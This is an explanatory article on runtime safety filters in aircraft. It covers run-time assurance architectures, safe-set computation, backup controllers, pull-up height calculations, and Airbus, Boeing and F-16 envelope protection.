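# Runtime safety filters for pilots and autonomous flight controllers in aircraft

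## What a safety filter is and where it sits in a fly-by-wire aircraft

A runtime safety filter is a function in an aircraft's control system that checks each command from a pilot, autopilot or AI controller against the aircraft's present state. It passes on the command unchanged or replaces it with a safer one to keep the aircraft within a limit, such as a minimum altitude, a maximum g-load or the edge of a permitted block of airspace. Airbus has built simple filters into its airliners since the A320 entered service in 1988, and since 2014 American F-16 fighters have carried one that pulls the aircraft out of a dive towards the ground. Control engineers now want to put filters around flight software that learns its behaviour from data, because they can seldom prove such software safe before it flies.

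The *primary controller* is the pilot or autonomous flight controller that issues the commands. *Run-time assurance* (RTA) is an architecture in which a trusted monitor and backup limit the behaviour of a less trusted primary controller during operation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) observe in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that many fields have reinvented the idea independently. They list other names for it, including sandboxing, active safety and conflict resolution.

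### One command, from the stick to the control surfaces

An aeroplane steers by moving hinged surfaces. The elevator on the tail pitches the nose up or down, the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. In small and older aircraft, rods, cables and pulleys join these surfaces to the pilot's controls. *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that fly-by-wire replaces this physical connection with an electrical one. Computers turn the pilot's or autopilot's commands into movements of the surfaces.

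When a pilot pulls back on the stick of a fly-by-wire fighter, sensors convert the movement into an electrical signal. The flight control computer treats the signal as a request for an aircraft motion, such as a pitch rate or load factor, rather than an elevator position. Load factor is lift divided by weight, and the pilot feels it as g. It is 1 in straight and level flight. In a level turn it equals one divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank takes 2 g and a 75-degree bank nearly 4. The computer compares the request with gyroscope and accelerometer measurements, calculates the control surface deflections that would produce the motion, and sends them to the actuators. Sensors at each surface report its position back to the computer, and the cycle repeats.

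An autopilot or an AI controller can issue commands in the same form as a pilot's stick input, as a demand for a roll rate or a load factor. A filter fits naturally between these commands and the calculation of surface deflections, because all commands pass through that point in units close to those of the limits it enforces.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter flight-tested on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. The pilot's stick commands a pitch rate and a roll rate. Software converts the pitch rate into a load factor, and the filter receives the load factor and roll rate together with the aircraft's state. The filter then outputs a load factor and roll rate, which may differ from the pilot's. A Lockheed Martin module converts the load factor back into a pitch rate, and the lower layers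 of the flight control system work out how to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The filter does not move these surfaces directly, so it depends on the lower layers to stabilise the aircraft and carry out its commands.

Designers can put filters at higher levels too. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with a filter at each of four layers, which check the stabilizing commands, the guidance between waypoints, the waypoints themselves and the assignment of mission tasks, respectively. A related device, the reference governor, sits upstream of the primary controller and changes the target that an autopilot receives without changing the autopilot's output. Hobbs and colleagues do not count it as run-time assurance.

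### Two aims, in a fixed order

Stripped of hardware, the filter is a mathematical function. Write *x* for the state of the aircraft, *d* for the command that the primary controller desires, and *u* for the command that actually goes on to the flight controls. Then

*u* = *F*(*x*, *d*).

In the model that Singletary and colleagues used, *x* consists of eight numbers: the roll, pitch and yaw angles, the position north and east, the altitude, the roll rate and the load factor. Each of *d* and *u* consists of two numbers, a roll rate and a load factor.

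According to Hobbs and colleagues, the function must keep the aircraft within the stated limits and keep *u* as close to *d* as those limits allow. Designers usually measure closeness by the size of the difference between the two commands, though they may prefer to add up the deviation over time. Closeness counts only among safe commands, so when *d* is safe, *u* should equal *d* and the pilot should notice nothing.

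Either aim would be easy to meet without the other. A device that ignored the pilot and flew level circles over an empty desert would respect every altitude limit, and a plain wire would never alter a command. The engineering difficulty is intervening late enough to avoid restricting the primary controller unnecessarily, but early enough for the intervention to work. An intervention is a *nuisance activation* if the primary controller would have stayed safe without it, and much of the design effort in real systems goes into avoiding these.

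Many filters also need a *backup controller*, a predefined control law that brings the aircraft to a safe condition. It can be as simple as a wings-level pull-up or a level turn. In the classic layout, a monitor checks for an approaching violation, the backup controller continuously calculates its own command, and decision logic selects which command goes through. Engineers disagree about how far they must trust the backup in advance. Some verify it thoroughly before flight, while others let even an unverified program generate escape manoeuvres, provided the filter checks each one by simulation on board and keeps the last one that passed in reserve.

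Backups also differ in how long they stay in control. A recovery controller deals with the emergency and returns control as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over the remaining tasks after the primary controller has behaved incorrectly, usually with some loss of performance. Most aircraft filters in this field use recovery controllers.

### Why one device can supervise a person and a machine

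The value of *F*(*x*, *d*) does not depend on how the primary controller arrived at *d*. A load factor of 5 g has the same effect on the aircraft whether a pilot or a neural network commanded it, so the filter needs a model of the aircraft only. This greatly simplifies the safety proof. Engineers proving a controller safe by itself must account for everything it might do in every situation, whereas for a filter they must show that no command that would lead to a violation gets through. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time someone changes the primary controller.

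A filter with no model of its primary controller has no information about intent. A steep descent towards a runway and a steep descent towards a hillside can involve similar speeds, attitudes and stick positions, so designers have to supply the missing context by hand. For example, the requirements for the F-16's ground-avoidance system bar it from activating during landings and aerial refuelling.

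The guarantee also depends on how accurately the equations model the aircraft. If the real aircraft behaves significantly differently from the model, the proof provides little assurance, whether a human or a computer is flying.

The case for using the same filter with a human pilot or an AI is so far stronger in theory than in flight testing. Singletary and colleagues present their filter as a supervisor for both, and an AI can fly the VISTA. In all of their flight tests, though, the primary controller was a human pilot, sometimes instructed to try to break the limits. The mathematics also applies to an AI, but the flight experience carries over less directly, because a learned controller may send the filter patterns of commands that no test pilot would think of.

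### What the filter is for

With pilots, the most dramatic reason is *g-induced loss of consciousness*. In a hard turn or pull-up, acceleration drives blood towards the legs and abdomen. Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart pumps less to the brain, and the pilot passes out if the body cannot compensate. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and stresses that vision may dim and attention and judgement may suffer before the pilot passes out, and that confusion can persist after waking. In the surveys it collects, 8.2% of 594 Chinese fighter pilots and aircrew reported at least one g-induced loss of consciousness, as did 14.8% of 809 British fighter aircrew. These figures may well be too low, because high g also interferes with forming new memories, so some pilots will not remember the episode.

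Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014), in *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, analysed 760 episodes in which people lost consciousness under high g in military centrifuges. They were unconscious for a mean of 10.4 seconds, with a range from 1 to 38. The operators stopped the centrifuge as soon as a subject passed out. The mean was about 8 seconds when the load fell by at least 1 g per second, and over 13 seconds when it fell at less than half that rate. A pilot could be out of action for longer, because the load may not fall as quickly in an aircraft with nobody in control, and these times exclude the confusion after waking.

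In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

Pilots who are wide awake can also have a *controlled flight into terrain*, an accident in which a crew unintentionally flies an airworthy aircraft, fully under control, into land, water or an obstacle. SKYbrary's aviation-safety entry *Controlled Flight Into Terrain (CFIT)* lists fatigue, disorientation and the extra workload of bad weather among the contributing factors, and says crews are generally unaware of the danger until it is too late. These accidents made up 16% of fatal accidents in commercial aviation between 2016 and 2025, according to the 2025 *Annual Safety Report* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Loss of control in flight accounted for more than 37% over the past decade. A filter that limits how close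 the aircraft comes to a stall is relevant to some of these loss-of-control accidents.

These shares measure the size of the problem but don't estimate how many lives a filter would save. Most controlled flights into terrain happen during approach and landing, when a simple altitude floor would be useless because the aircraft has to come close to the ground.

Learned controllers are hard to prove safe. Manufacturers must develop a function more rigorously the more severe its failure would be, and commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if its probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so testing alone cannot prove that a controller meets this standard. Mathematical analysis is the alternative, but it often fails for neural networks because they are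 too complex. Such controllers are already flying, however. In February 2026 AIAA (2026), the American society of aerospace engineers, relayed a Defense One report that Air Force test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile.

A filter lets engineers base the proof of safety on a smaller, simpler piece of software than the learned controller. But Hobbs and colleagues expect run-time assurance to add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller, not to replace it. They also advise against it where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, because every filter adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for a cyberattack.

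### Warnings and autopilots

A warning system may use the same sensors and predictions as a filter, but it relies on the pilot to act. The traffic collision avoidance system on airliners alerts the crew to another aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre, but in its usual form the pilot must fly it. The pilot may have information that the system lacks, but may also respond incorrectly, which IATA lists as a safety issue.

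The student over Arizona was unconscious and could not respond to warnings. A recorded voice called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Automatic ground collision avoidance, a safety filter, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

An autopilot does act, but towards a goal, such as holding an altitude or following a route. If its target altitude is lower than the ridge ahead, an ordinary autopilot will hold that altitude until the aircraft hits the ridge. A filter only enforces limits and, within them, leaves the flying to the pilot or another controller, with no destination or preferred altitude of its own. The difference is less clear during an intervention, when a backup controller flying a pull-up or a turn is in effect a small autopilot with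 one task. The industry's standard classification of aircraft systems separates the flight controls, which carry the pilot's direct inputs, from the automatic flight system, according to notes from HAW Hamburg, a German university of applied sciences. This separation hardly matters for a filter, because an autopilot is just another primary controller.

### Limiting, switching and adjusting

Filters intervene in three main ways. The simplest is to *limit* the command. If the permitted load factor runs from 0.2 to 4 g and the pilot commands 6 g, the filter sends on 4 g. Commands within the range pass unchanged. An earlier, cruder version is the control stop in mechanically controlled aircraft, a physical block that keeps a control surface from moving too far. Limiting works well when the restricted quantity follows the command closely, as load factor does. It protects an altitude floor poorly,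 because no fixed range of load factors is safe at every height and rate of descent.

A filter can instead *switch* to a backup controller. It passes the primary controller's commands through unchanged until a violation is close, then discards them and flies a predefined manoeuvre. Engineers can test this manoeuvre thoroughly beforehand, and pilots can learn to recognise it. But the change is abrupt, and a filter that returns control too readily may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears the actuators and unsettles anyone on board.

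The remaining approach is to *adjust* the command by degrees. Some filters solve a small optimisation problem at each instant to find the safe command nearest to the desired one. Others blend the primary controller's command with the backup's in changing proportions. With *b* for the backup's command and λ for its share, a number from 0 to 1, the result is

*u* = (1 − λ)*d* + λ*b*.

If the pilot commands 3 g, the backup controller commands 1 g, and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives a command for 2.5 g. As the aircraft approaches the limit, λ rises and the pilot's influence gradually fades. Finding the nearest safe command takes more computation than switching to the backup. Blending avoids that optimisation, but for part of the time the aircraft follows a compromise that neither the pilot nor the backup controller commanded.

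## How a filter works out which states are safe

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 20 degrees and 200 m/s, 100 m above its minimum altitude, and can pull up at no more than 3 g. Even if the pilot pulls up at once, the aircraft will lose about 121 m before it levels off, and will drop below the minimum in about two seconds. A filter therefore has to work out whether the aircraft can still avoid breaking the limit, given its speed, its dive angle and the g available. If the filter only compared the present altitude with the minimum, it would always act too late in a dive.

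### The constraint set and the safe set

Engineers write a limit as a function *h* of the aircraft's state *x* that is zero or positive when the aircraft meets the limit. For an altitude floor, *h*(*x*) is the altitude minus the minimum altitude. For a straight airspace boundary, it can be the distance to the boundary. The *constraint set* consists of all states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The diving aircraft has *h* = 100, so its state is in the constraint set.

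The *safe set* contains only the states in the constraint set from which the aircraft can stay within the limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft. A wingman just over 30 m away and closing fast meets the requirement but may not have time to turn, climb or descend.

A set is *forward invariant* if an aircraft that starts in it never leaves it. Whether this holds depends on both the aircraft and the control law flying it. A set is *control invariant* if at least one control law, within the physical limits of the controls, makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is the viability kernel, or maximal safe set. From a state outside it, no sequence of commands will prevent a violation.

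In very simple cases, engineers can calculate this largest set exactly. Hobbs and colleagues do so for a vehicle moving straight towards an obstacle with limited braking. At distance *d*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). A vehicle that can slow by 1 m/s every second is therefore safe at 10 m/s from 50 m away. At 11 m/s it is already unsafe, because it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes as hard as it can.

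Testing whether a set is control invariant requires checking only its edge. At every point there, some available command must keep *h* from falling. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents this condition as a version of Nagumo's theorem for controlled systems. The constraint set for an altitude floor fails the test. If an aircraft is exactly at the floor and descending, *h* is falling at the rate of descent, and no command can change that rate instantly. A higher load factor raises the nose over time, which then slows the descent. Control barrier functions extend the test by also limiting how fast *h* may fall before the aircraft reaches the edge.

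### Computing the set in advance

Engineers can compute the safe set on the ground and load it into the aircraft as a formula or a table. They call this an *explicit* safe set. In flight, the filter only has to check whether the aircraft's current state is in the set.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the standard way to compute the largest safe set. It gives each state *x* a value *W*(*x*). Each possible sequence of commands from *x* has a lowest value that *h* will ever reach, and *W*(*x*) is the highest of these lowest values. Some sequence of commands keeps the aircraft within the limit forever if and only if *W*(*x*) is zero or more.

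Computers find *W* by dividing the state space into a grid and working backwards from the violations. They start with *W* = *h* everywhere and then repeatedly replace the value at each grid point by

*W*(*x*) = min{ *h*(*x*), the highest *W* that any command can reach in the next time step }.

The starting values mark the states that already break the limit. The first pass adds the states from which the aircraft cannot avoid breaking it within one time step, the second adds those from which it cannot avoid doing so within two, and so on until the values stop changing. As the time step shrinks toward zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

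The grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 50 points for each variable, two variables need 2,500 grid points and four need 6.25 million. The eight-variable aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues used would need about 39 trillion, and storing the values at four bytes each would take about 156 terabytes. Wang and colleagues used five variables to describe a model car on a race track, and computing the set took a grid of about 159 million points. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables.

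Even small problems have usually taken seconds to minutes, according to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), so engineers have generally done these calculations before the mission. Solving the smallest problems during operation is becoming possible. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, with 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points per variable it took 0.22 seconds, because a finer grid needs shorter time steps as well as more points. They note that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method could easily handle a wings-level pull-up at constant speed, which has only three variables (altitude, pitch angle and load factor), but not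 an aircraft that may also roll and turn near an airspace boundary, because that adds too many variables.

Neural networks can approximate *W* for larger systems, but the approximation alone does not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues checked their networks for a seven-variable race car by simulating a million starting states for two seconds each. The simulations showed with very high confidence that at most 1% of the states in the certified set were unsafe. That is useful evidence for a race car, but 1% is far too high for an aircraft filter that is meant to prove safety.

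A set computed in advance can also become outdated, for example if air traffic control closes a block of airspace or the aircraft loses some of its control power.

### Simulating the way out

Alternatively, the filter can test only the aircraft's current state, without computing the whole safe set. Many times a second, it simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over now. If the simulated aircraft reaches a known safe condition without breaking a limit, the current state is safe. Engineers call the set of all states that pass this test *implicit*, because the aircraft carries no formula or table for it.

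The method needs a *backup set*, a small set inside the constraint set that is forward invariant under the backup controller. For a car, it can be standing still. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so designers often use level circling. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simulated aircraft limited to between −1 and 4 g, a set of level circular orbits is invariant and respects the limits. In the F-16 flight tests, the backup was a level turn. For a simple pull-up, the backup set can be all level or climbing flight above the floor, with a controller that stops the descent and then holds the aircraft level.

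Let *h*<sub>b</sub> be a function that is zero or positive inside the backup set, and let *T* be the length of the simulation. The filter calculates

*h*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) = min{ *h*<sub>b</sub> at the end of the simulated backup, the lowest *h* along it }.

In symbols, with φ(τ, *x*) for the state that the aircraft reaches after flying the backup for τ seconds from *x*,

*h*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) = min{ *h*<sub>b</sub>(φ(*T*, *x*)), min *h*(φ(τ, *x*)) over all τ from 0 to *T* }.

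If *h*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) is zero or more, the state is safe, for the following reasons:

1. *h*<sub>I</sub> is the smaller of the two quantities in the braces, so neither of them is negative.
2. Since *h* never drops below zero along the simulated path, the aircraft stays within the limit for the whole *T* seconds.
3. Since *h*<sub>b</sub> is not negative at the end, the aircraft is then in the backup set.
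4. The backup controller keeps the aircraft in the backup set from then on, and every state in that set is within the limit.

A simulation of a few seconds is therefore enough to determine whether the aircraft stays safe for all later time, provided the filter also checks the end state. Suppose the filter simulates only one second of the pull-up for the aircraft that starts 100 m above the floor. The aircraft loses about 59 m in that second, so it is still above the floor, but its nose is still about 14 degrees down and it will go through the floor a second later. Because it is neither level nor climbing at the end of the simulation, *h*<sub>b</sub> is negative and the filter rejects the state.

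The states with *h*<sub>I</sub> ≥ 0 also form a forward invariant set under the backup controller. One second into the backup manoeuvre, the aircraft is still on a path that has already passed the test, and the extra second of flight at the end of that path lies in the backup set. Singletary and colleagues rely on this theorem, which lets the primary controller do anything as long as the backup has taken over by the time *h*<sub>I</sub> falls to zero.

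This method takes little computation compared with a grid. For an eight-variable model, the filter steps eight equations forward in time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers can shorten the simulation in flight by computing a larger backup set beforehand. A longer simulation makes up for a small backup set, but it gives small errors more time to grow.

### What the proof takes for granted

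Engineers must prove before flight that the backup set is invariant. A circle at exactly one altitude and bank angle is invariant in the equations, but even a slight gust would push an aircraft off it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise using a backup controller that steers the aircraft back to the circle, or finding a larger invariant region around it. The proof that an aircraft can stay in the set for ever also applies only to the model. If the model has no variable for fuel, its aircraft can circle indefinitely, while a real one would eventually run out.

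The aircraft must be able to carry out the backup's commands. If the simulation assumes 5 g and the aircraft can pull only 3 g, the filter will accept states the aircraft cannot escape. The functions *h* and *h*<sub>b</sub> and the backup control law must also be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning they have no jumps and their slopes stay bounded. Ordinary limits on altitude and distance satisfy this condition.

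The proof covers every instant of the path, but a computer checks only a finite number of points. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that the set checked this way is a relaxation of the true set, so it can include states that the full test would reject. How much this matters depends on the limit being checked. At the bottom of a 3 g pull-up, an aircraft checked every half second can dip only about 0.6 m below its lowest sampled altitude. At 200 m/s, however, it also travels 100 m between samples, so the check could miss a radio mast in its path. Designers can check more points or add a margin.

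Finally, the argument assumes that the model is exact, that the filter has the exact current state and that the backup starts at once. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) adds margins for disturbances, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for errors in the estimated state. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single simulated path with bounds on every state that a spacecraft could reach. The filter first bounds where the primary controller's command could take the craft in a short time, given any disturbance within a stated range. It then bounds where the backup could take the craft from those states. The filter passes the command only if all the states within these bounds meet the limit and all the final ones lie in the backup set.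 On a laboratory test bed that updated its commands about ten times a second, each check took about a millisecond.

### Safe states that the test rejects

A negative *h*<sub>I</sub> means that this particular backup manoeuvre would fail, but a harder pull or a turn might still succeed. The implicit set is therefore usually smaller than the largest safe set, and the filter intervenes earlier than it needs to. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) observes that the size of the set depends on the choice of backup controller.

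Wang and colleagues compared the implicit set with the largest safe set from the grid calculation for their five-variable race car. The car's backup manoeuvre slowed it almost to its minimum speed while steering away from the edge of the track. The implicit set had a false-unsafe rate of 7.22%, because it relies on that one manoeuvre. It also had a false-safe rate of 2.35%, which would be zero with a truly invariant backup set and exact calculations. When they put a smoothed version of *h*<sub>I</sub> into a filter, only 73 of 100 simulated runs finished without a collision. They suspect the smoothing, a seemingly harmless change that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

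Designers can recover some of the lost states by simulating several backup manoeuvres. A state is safe if any manoeuvre passes, so the filter can take the largest of their *h*<sub>I</sub> values.

### Several limits at once

Aircraft usually have to respect more than one limit, and the *smallest* margin is then the one that counts. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is the margin above the floor, *h*<sub>2</sub> the margin below a ceiling and *h*<sub>3</sub> the distance to an airspace boundary, designers set

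*h*(*x*) = min{ *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*), *h*<sub>3</sub>(*x*) }.

An aircraft 300 m above the floor, 900 m below the ceiling and 2,000 m from the boundary has *h* = 300, the smallest of the three margins. This minimum is nonnegative exactly when all three margins are, so the rest of the method works unchanged. The minimum has a kink wherever a different limit becomes the tightest, but it is still Lipschitz continuous if the separate margin functions are.

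Designers must combine the limits before they simulate the backup, because an aircraft can be in the safe set for each limit separately and still have no manoeuvre that satisfies them all. Suppose a diving aircraft is close to both the floor and a boundary straight ahead. A pull-up would clear the floor but cross the boundary, while a hard turn would avoid the boundary but lose too much height. Taking the smallest margin to any limit along one simulated path reveals the conflict, because a single manoeuvre has to satisfy every limit.

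Margins in different units, such as 300 m and half a g, are not comparable. The sign of their minimum is still correct, but the scale matters in filters that use the size of *h*<sub>I</sub> to decide how strongly to intervene. For the airspace boundary, Singletary and colleagues converted the distance into a time to collision.

### How much height a pull-up takes

For a wings-level pull-up, the lowest point of the backup has a formula, so the filter need not simulate anything. Let *V* be the speed, θ the dive angle below the horizon, *n* the load factor and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². In the wings-level model of Singletary and colleagues, the aircraft loses height at a rate of *V* sin θ, and the dive angle shrinks at a rate of (*g*/*V*)(*n* − cos θ). Dividing one by the other gives the height lost for each small change in angle:

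*V*² sin θ / [*g*(*n* − cos θ)].

With *V* and *n* constant, adding this up from the initial dive angle to level flight gives

height lost = (*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos θ)/(*n* − 1)].

At 200 m/s, *V*²/*g* is about 4,077 m. For a 20-degree dive and a 3 g pull-up, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2.060/2, and its logarithm is about 0.0297, so the aircraft loses about 121 m. It takes about 3.5 seconds to level off. If it starts 300 m above the floor, *h* is 300 m and *h*<sub>I</sub> is about 179 m.

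Any delay before the pull-up adds to this height, because the aircraft keeps diving and loses 200 × sin 20°, or about 68 m, every second. The table shows the total height needed for different load factors and delays.

| Load factor in the pull-up | No delay | 1 second's delay | 2 seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 239 m | 307 m | 376 m |
| 3 g | 121 m | 190 m | 258 m |
| 4 g | 81 m | 150 m | 218 m |
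| 5 g | 61 m | 129 m | 198 m |

Pulling 3 g instead of 2 g saves 118 m of altitude, but going from 3 to 5 g saves only another 60 m, which is less than the aircraft loses during a one-second delay. An agile fighter therefore gains more from a filter that reacts promptly than from a slightly harder pull. An aircraft limited to 2 g has to start its recovery much higher, whatever its reaction time.

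Speed and dive angle matter even more. The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so at 400 m/s the 3 g recovery loses about 485 m. At the original speed, doubling the dive angle to 40 degrees increases the height lost to about 451 m.

The formula leaves out several effects that a simulation can include. If thrust and drag cancelled out, gravity would add about 6 m/s to the aircraft's speed during the 3 g recovery. The load factor also takes time to build up. If it approaches the commanded value with a time constant of half a second, the aircraft loses roughly another 30 m. Finally, the wings may not be level when the recovery begins. An aircraft banked at 90 degrees that rolls at 90 degrees per second needs one second before it can pull straight up, and its nose keeps dropping while it rolls.

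## Limiting the command: envelope protection in airliners and fighters

A filter that only limits commands doesn't need a stored safe set or a simulated escape. In fly-by-wire aircraft, engineers call such limits *envelope protection*. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which the aircraft stays controllable and structurally sound. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* notes that pilots of older aircraft feel the air resisting the controls, but that nothing stops them from stalling, flying too fast or banking too steeply.

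### The limits in an Airbus

Airbus (2023) lists protections for load factor, pitch attitude, bank angle, angle of attack and speed. All of them apply in *normal law*, the mode that the flight control computers use when everything works. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which the wing stalls: the airflow breaks away from it and lift drops.

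| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g; 0 to 2 g with the slats extended for take-off or landing |
| Pitch attitude | 15° nose down to 30° nose up, or 25° nose up at low speed |
| Bank angle | 67° |
| Angle of attack | A maximum just short of the stall, which varies with the flap setting |
| Speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed, which is 330 knots on the A330 at lower altitudes |

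The bank limit matches the load-factor limit. A level turn at 2.5 g takes a bank of about 66 degrees, so the aircraft could not hold its altitude in a much steeper turn. If the pilot lets go of the stick at more than 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33. The computers raise the nose to slow the aircraft if it flies too fast, and they also command full thrust if the angle of attack grows too large.

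The limits on load factor and angle of attack both restrain a pull on the stick, at different speeds. At a fixed angle of attack, lift grows with the square of the speed. Let *V*<sub>m</sub> be the speed at which the wing, at its maximum permitted angle of attack, just carries the aircraft's weight. Ignoring the effects of flying close to the speed of sound, the highest load factor available at speed *V* is

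*n*<sub>max</sub> = min{ 2.5, (*V*/*V*<sub>m</sub>)² }.

At 1.3 times *V*<sub>m</sub>, a typical approach speed, the pilot can pull only about 1.7 g before reaching the angle-of-attack limit. The 2.5 g limit takes effect only above about 1.6 times *V*<sub>m</sub>.

### What full stick means

In normal flight, moving an Airbus sidestick forwards or backwards commands a load factor, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. The commanded load factor is 1 g with the stick centred and 2.5 g with it fully back, so half back stick commands 1.75 g if the scale is linear.

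Setting full stick to command the 2.5 g limit gives the pilot fine control all the way up to it. No stick position then commands an excessive load factor, so the filter never has to block one. If full stick instead commanded 5 g and the filter cut off everything above 2.5 g, the second half of the stick's travel would do nothing.

The scale changes near the stall. In its 2010 report on US Airways flight 1549, the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes the change using Airbus's operating manual. Above a threshold called *alpha-protection*, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft settles at the threshold. If the pilot pulls it fully back, the aircraft goes to the maximum, *alpha-max*. With *s* for the backward stick position, from 0 to 1, the demand is

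α = α<sub>prot</sub> + *s*(α<sub>max</sub> − α<sub>prot</sub>).

Before the crew of flight 1549 extended the flaps, the threshold was 8 degrees and the maximum was 11, so half back stick would have commanded 9.5 degrees. With the flaps at their second setting, the threshold rose to 14.5 degrees and the maximum to 17.5.

These protections do not maintain altitude. If the pilot holds full back stick with too little thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends at an angle of attack just below the stall.

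### Resistance in place of a limit

Boeing's 777 is also fly-by-wire, but none of its protections blocks a command. Bartley (2001) explains in *Boeing B-777* that when the pilot rolls past a preset bank angle, an actuator pushes back on the control wheel. The pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder. The control column also becomes much heavier when the pilot tries to fly too slowly or too fast.

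Bartley, a Boeing engineer, calls this envelope *protection* and reserves envelope *limiting* for designs that make it impossible to exceed the envelope. Airbus also calls its limits protections, so Boeing's limits are usually called *soft* and Airbus's *hard*.

In the notation of the earlier sections, a soft limit leaves *u* equal to *d* for every command, so strictly speaking it is not a safety filter. It influences *d* by requiring more force to give a dangerous command. This only works on a pilot who can feel the force, so an autonomous controller, such as a neural network, would need a hard limit.

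### The F-16's limiter

Fighters have another reason for hard limits. Designers made the F-16 unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds to improve its performance, and its computers continuously correct its pitch. At a high angle of attack, the tail may no longer produce enough force to push the nose back down, so the aircraft can pitch out of control or settle into a stall that is hard to recover from.

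The F-16's limiter sets the maximum load factor according to angle of attack. The pilot can command up to 9 g at angles of attack up to about 15 degrees. Above that, the limit falls, reaching about 1 g at about 25 degrees. Gilbert, Nguyen and Van Gunst's NASA study of a lightweight fighter prototype, *Simulator Study of the Effectiveness of an Automatic Control System*, found that limiting both load factor and angle of attack was necessary to prevent excursions to excessive angles of attack.

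A limiter can fail to hold the aircraft within its limits. NASA's *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, which used wind-tunnel data from the F-16, found that the simulated aircraft resisted swinging sideways out of control but could pitch out of control during rapid, large manoeuvres because of an effect called *inertia coupling*.

Most of a fighter's mass lies along its fuselage. If it rolls around its direction of flight with its nose raised above that direction, the rotation tends to fling the nose and tail outwards, which raises the nose further. With Ω for the roll rate, α for the angle of attack, and *I<sub>x</sub>* and *I<sub>z</sub>* for the moments of inertia in roll and yaw, the nose-up moment is

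½(*I<sub>z</sub>* − *I<sub>x</sub>*) Ω² sin 2α.

Doubling the roll rate quadruples this moment, while the force available from the tail is proportional to the square of the airspeed. In a fast roll at low speed, even full nose-down control may be too weak to keep the angle of attack below its limit, although no command exceeded that limit. Capping the command is therefore not enough to make the permitted states forward invariant. The designer also has to show that the controls are strong enough to keep the aircraft within those states, which may mean limiting the roll rate as well.

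The 9 g limit protects the airframe more than the pilot. The student who passed out over Arizona was turning at nearly 9 g, which the limiter allows.

### The engineering case for each

Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reports an argument between John Lauber, head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft designs for the pilots' union ALPA. Lauber argues for hard limits because an airline pilot may spend a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, and so has little idea what 2.5 g feels like. With hard limits, a pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick fully back at once without worrying about a stall or structural damage, instead of having to judge how hard to pull, as in a soft-limited aircraft.

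Rogers objected that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Airliner structures have a 50% reserve, so an aircraft with a 2.5 g limit should survive about 3.75 g. Exceeding the limit might damage the aircraft, but Rogers argued that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He also pointed out that Airbus's software includes a mode for recovering from abnormal attitudes, which implies that the aircraft can end up outside its envelope.

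By the pull-up formula from the previous section, an airliner descending at 20 degrees and 150 m/s needs about 90 m to level off at 2.5 g and 50 m at 3.75 g. Evans writes that about 100 feet (30 m) separates survival from death in most controlled flights into terrain, so saving 40 m could matter. But a one-second delay again loses more height, 51 m, than the extra load factor saves. The wing also cannot produce 3.75 g below about 1.9 times *V*<sub>m</sub>. On approach, where many of these accidents happen, the aircraft is too slow to reach even 2.5 g, so removing the load-factor limit would gain nothing.

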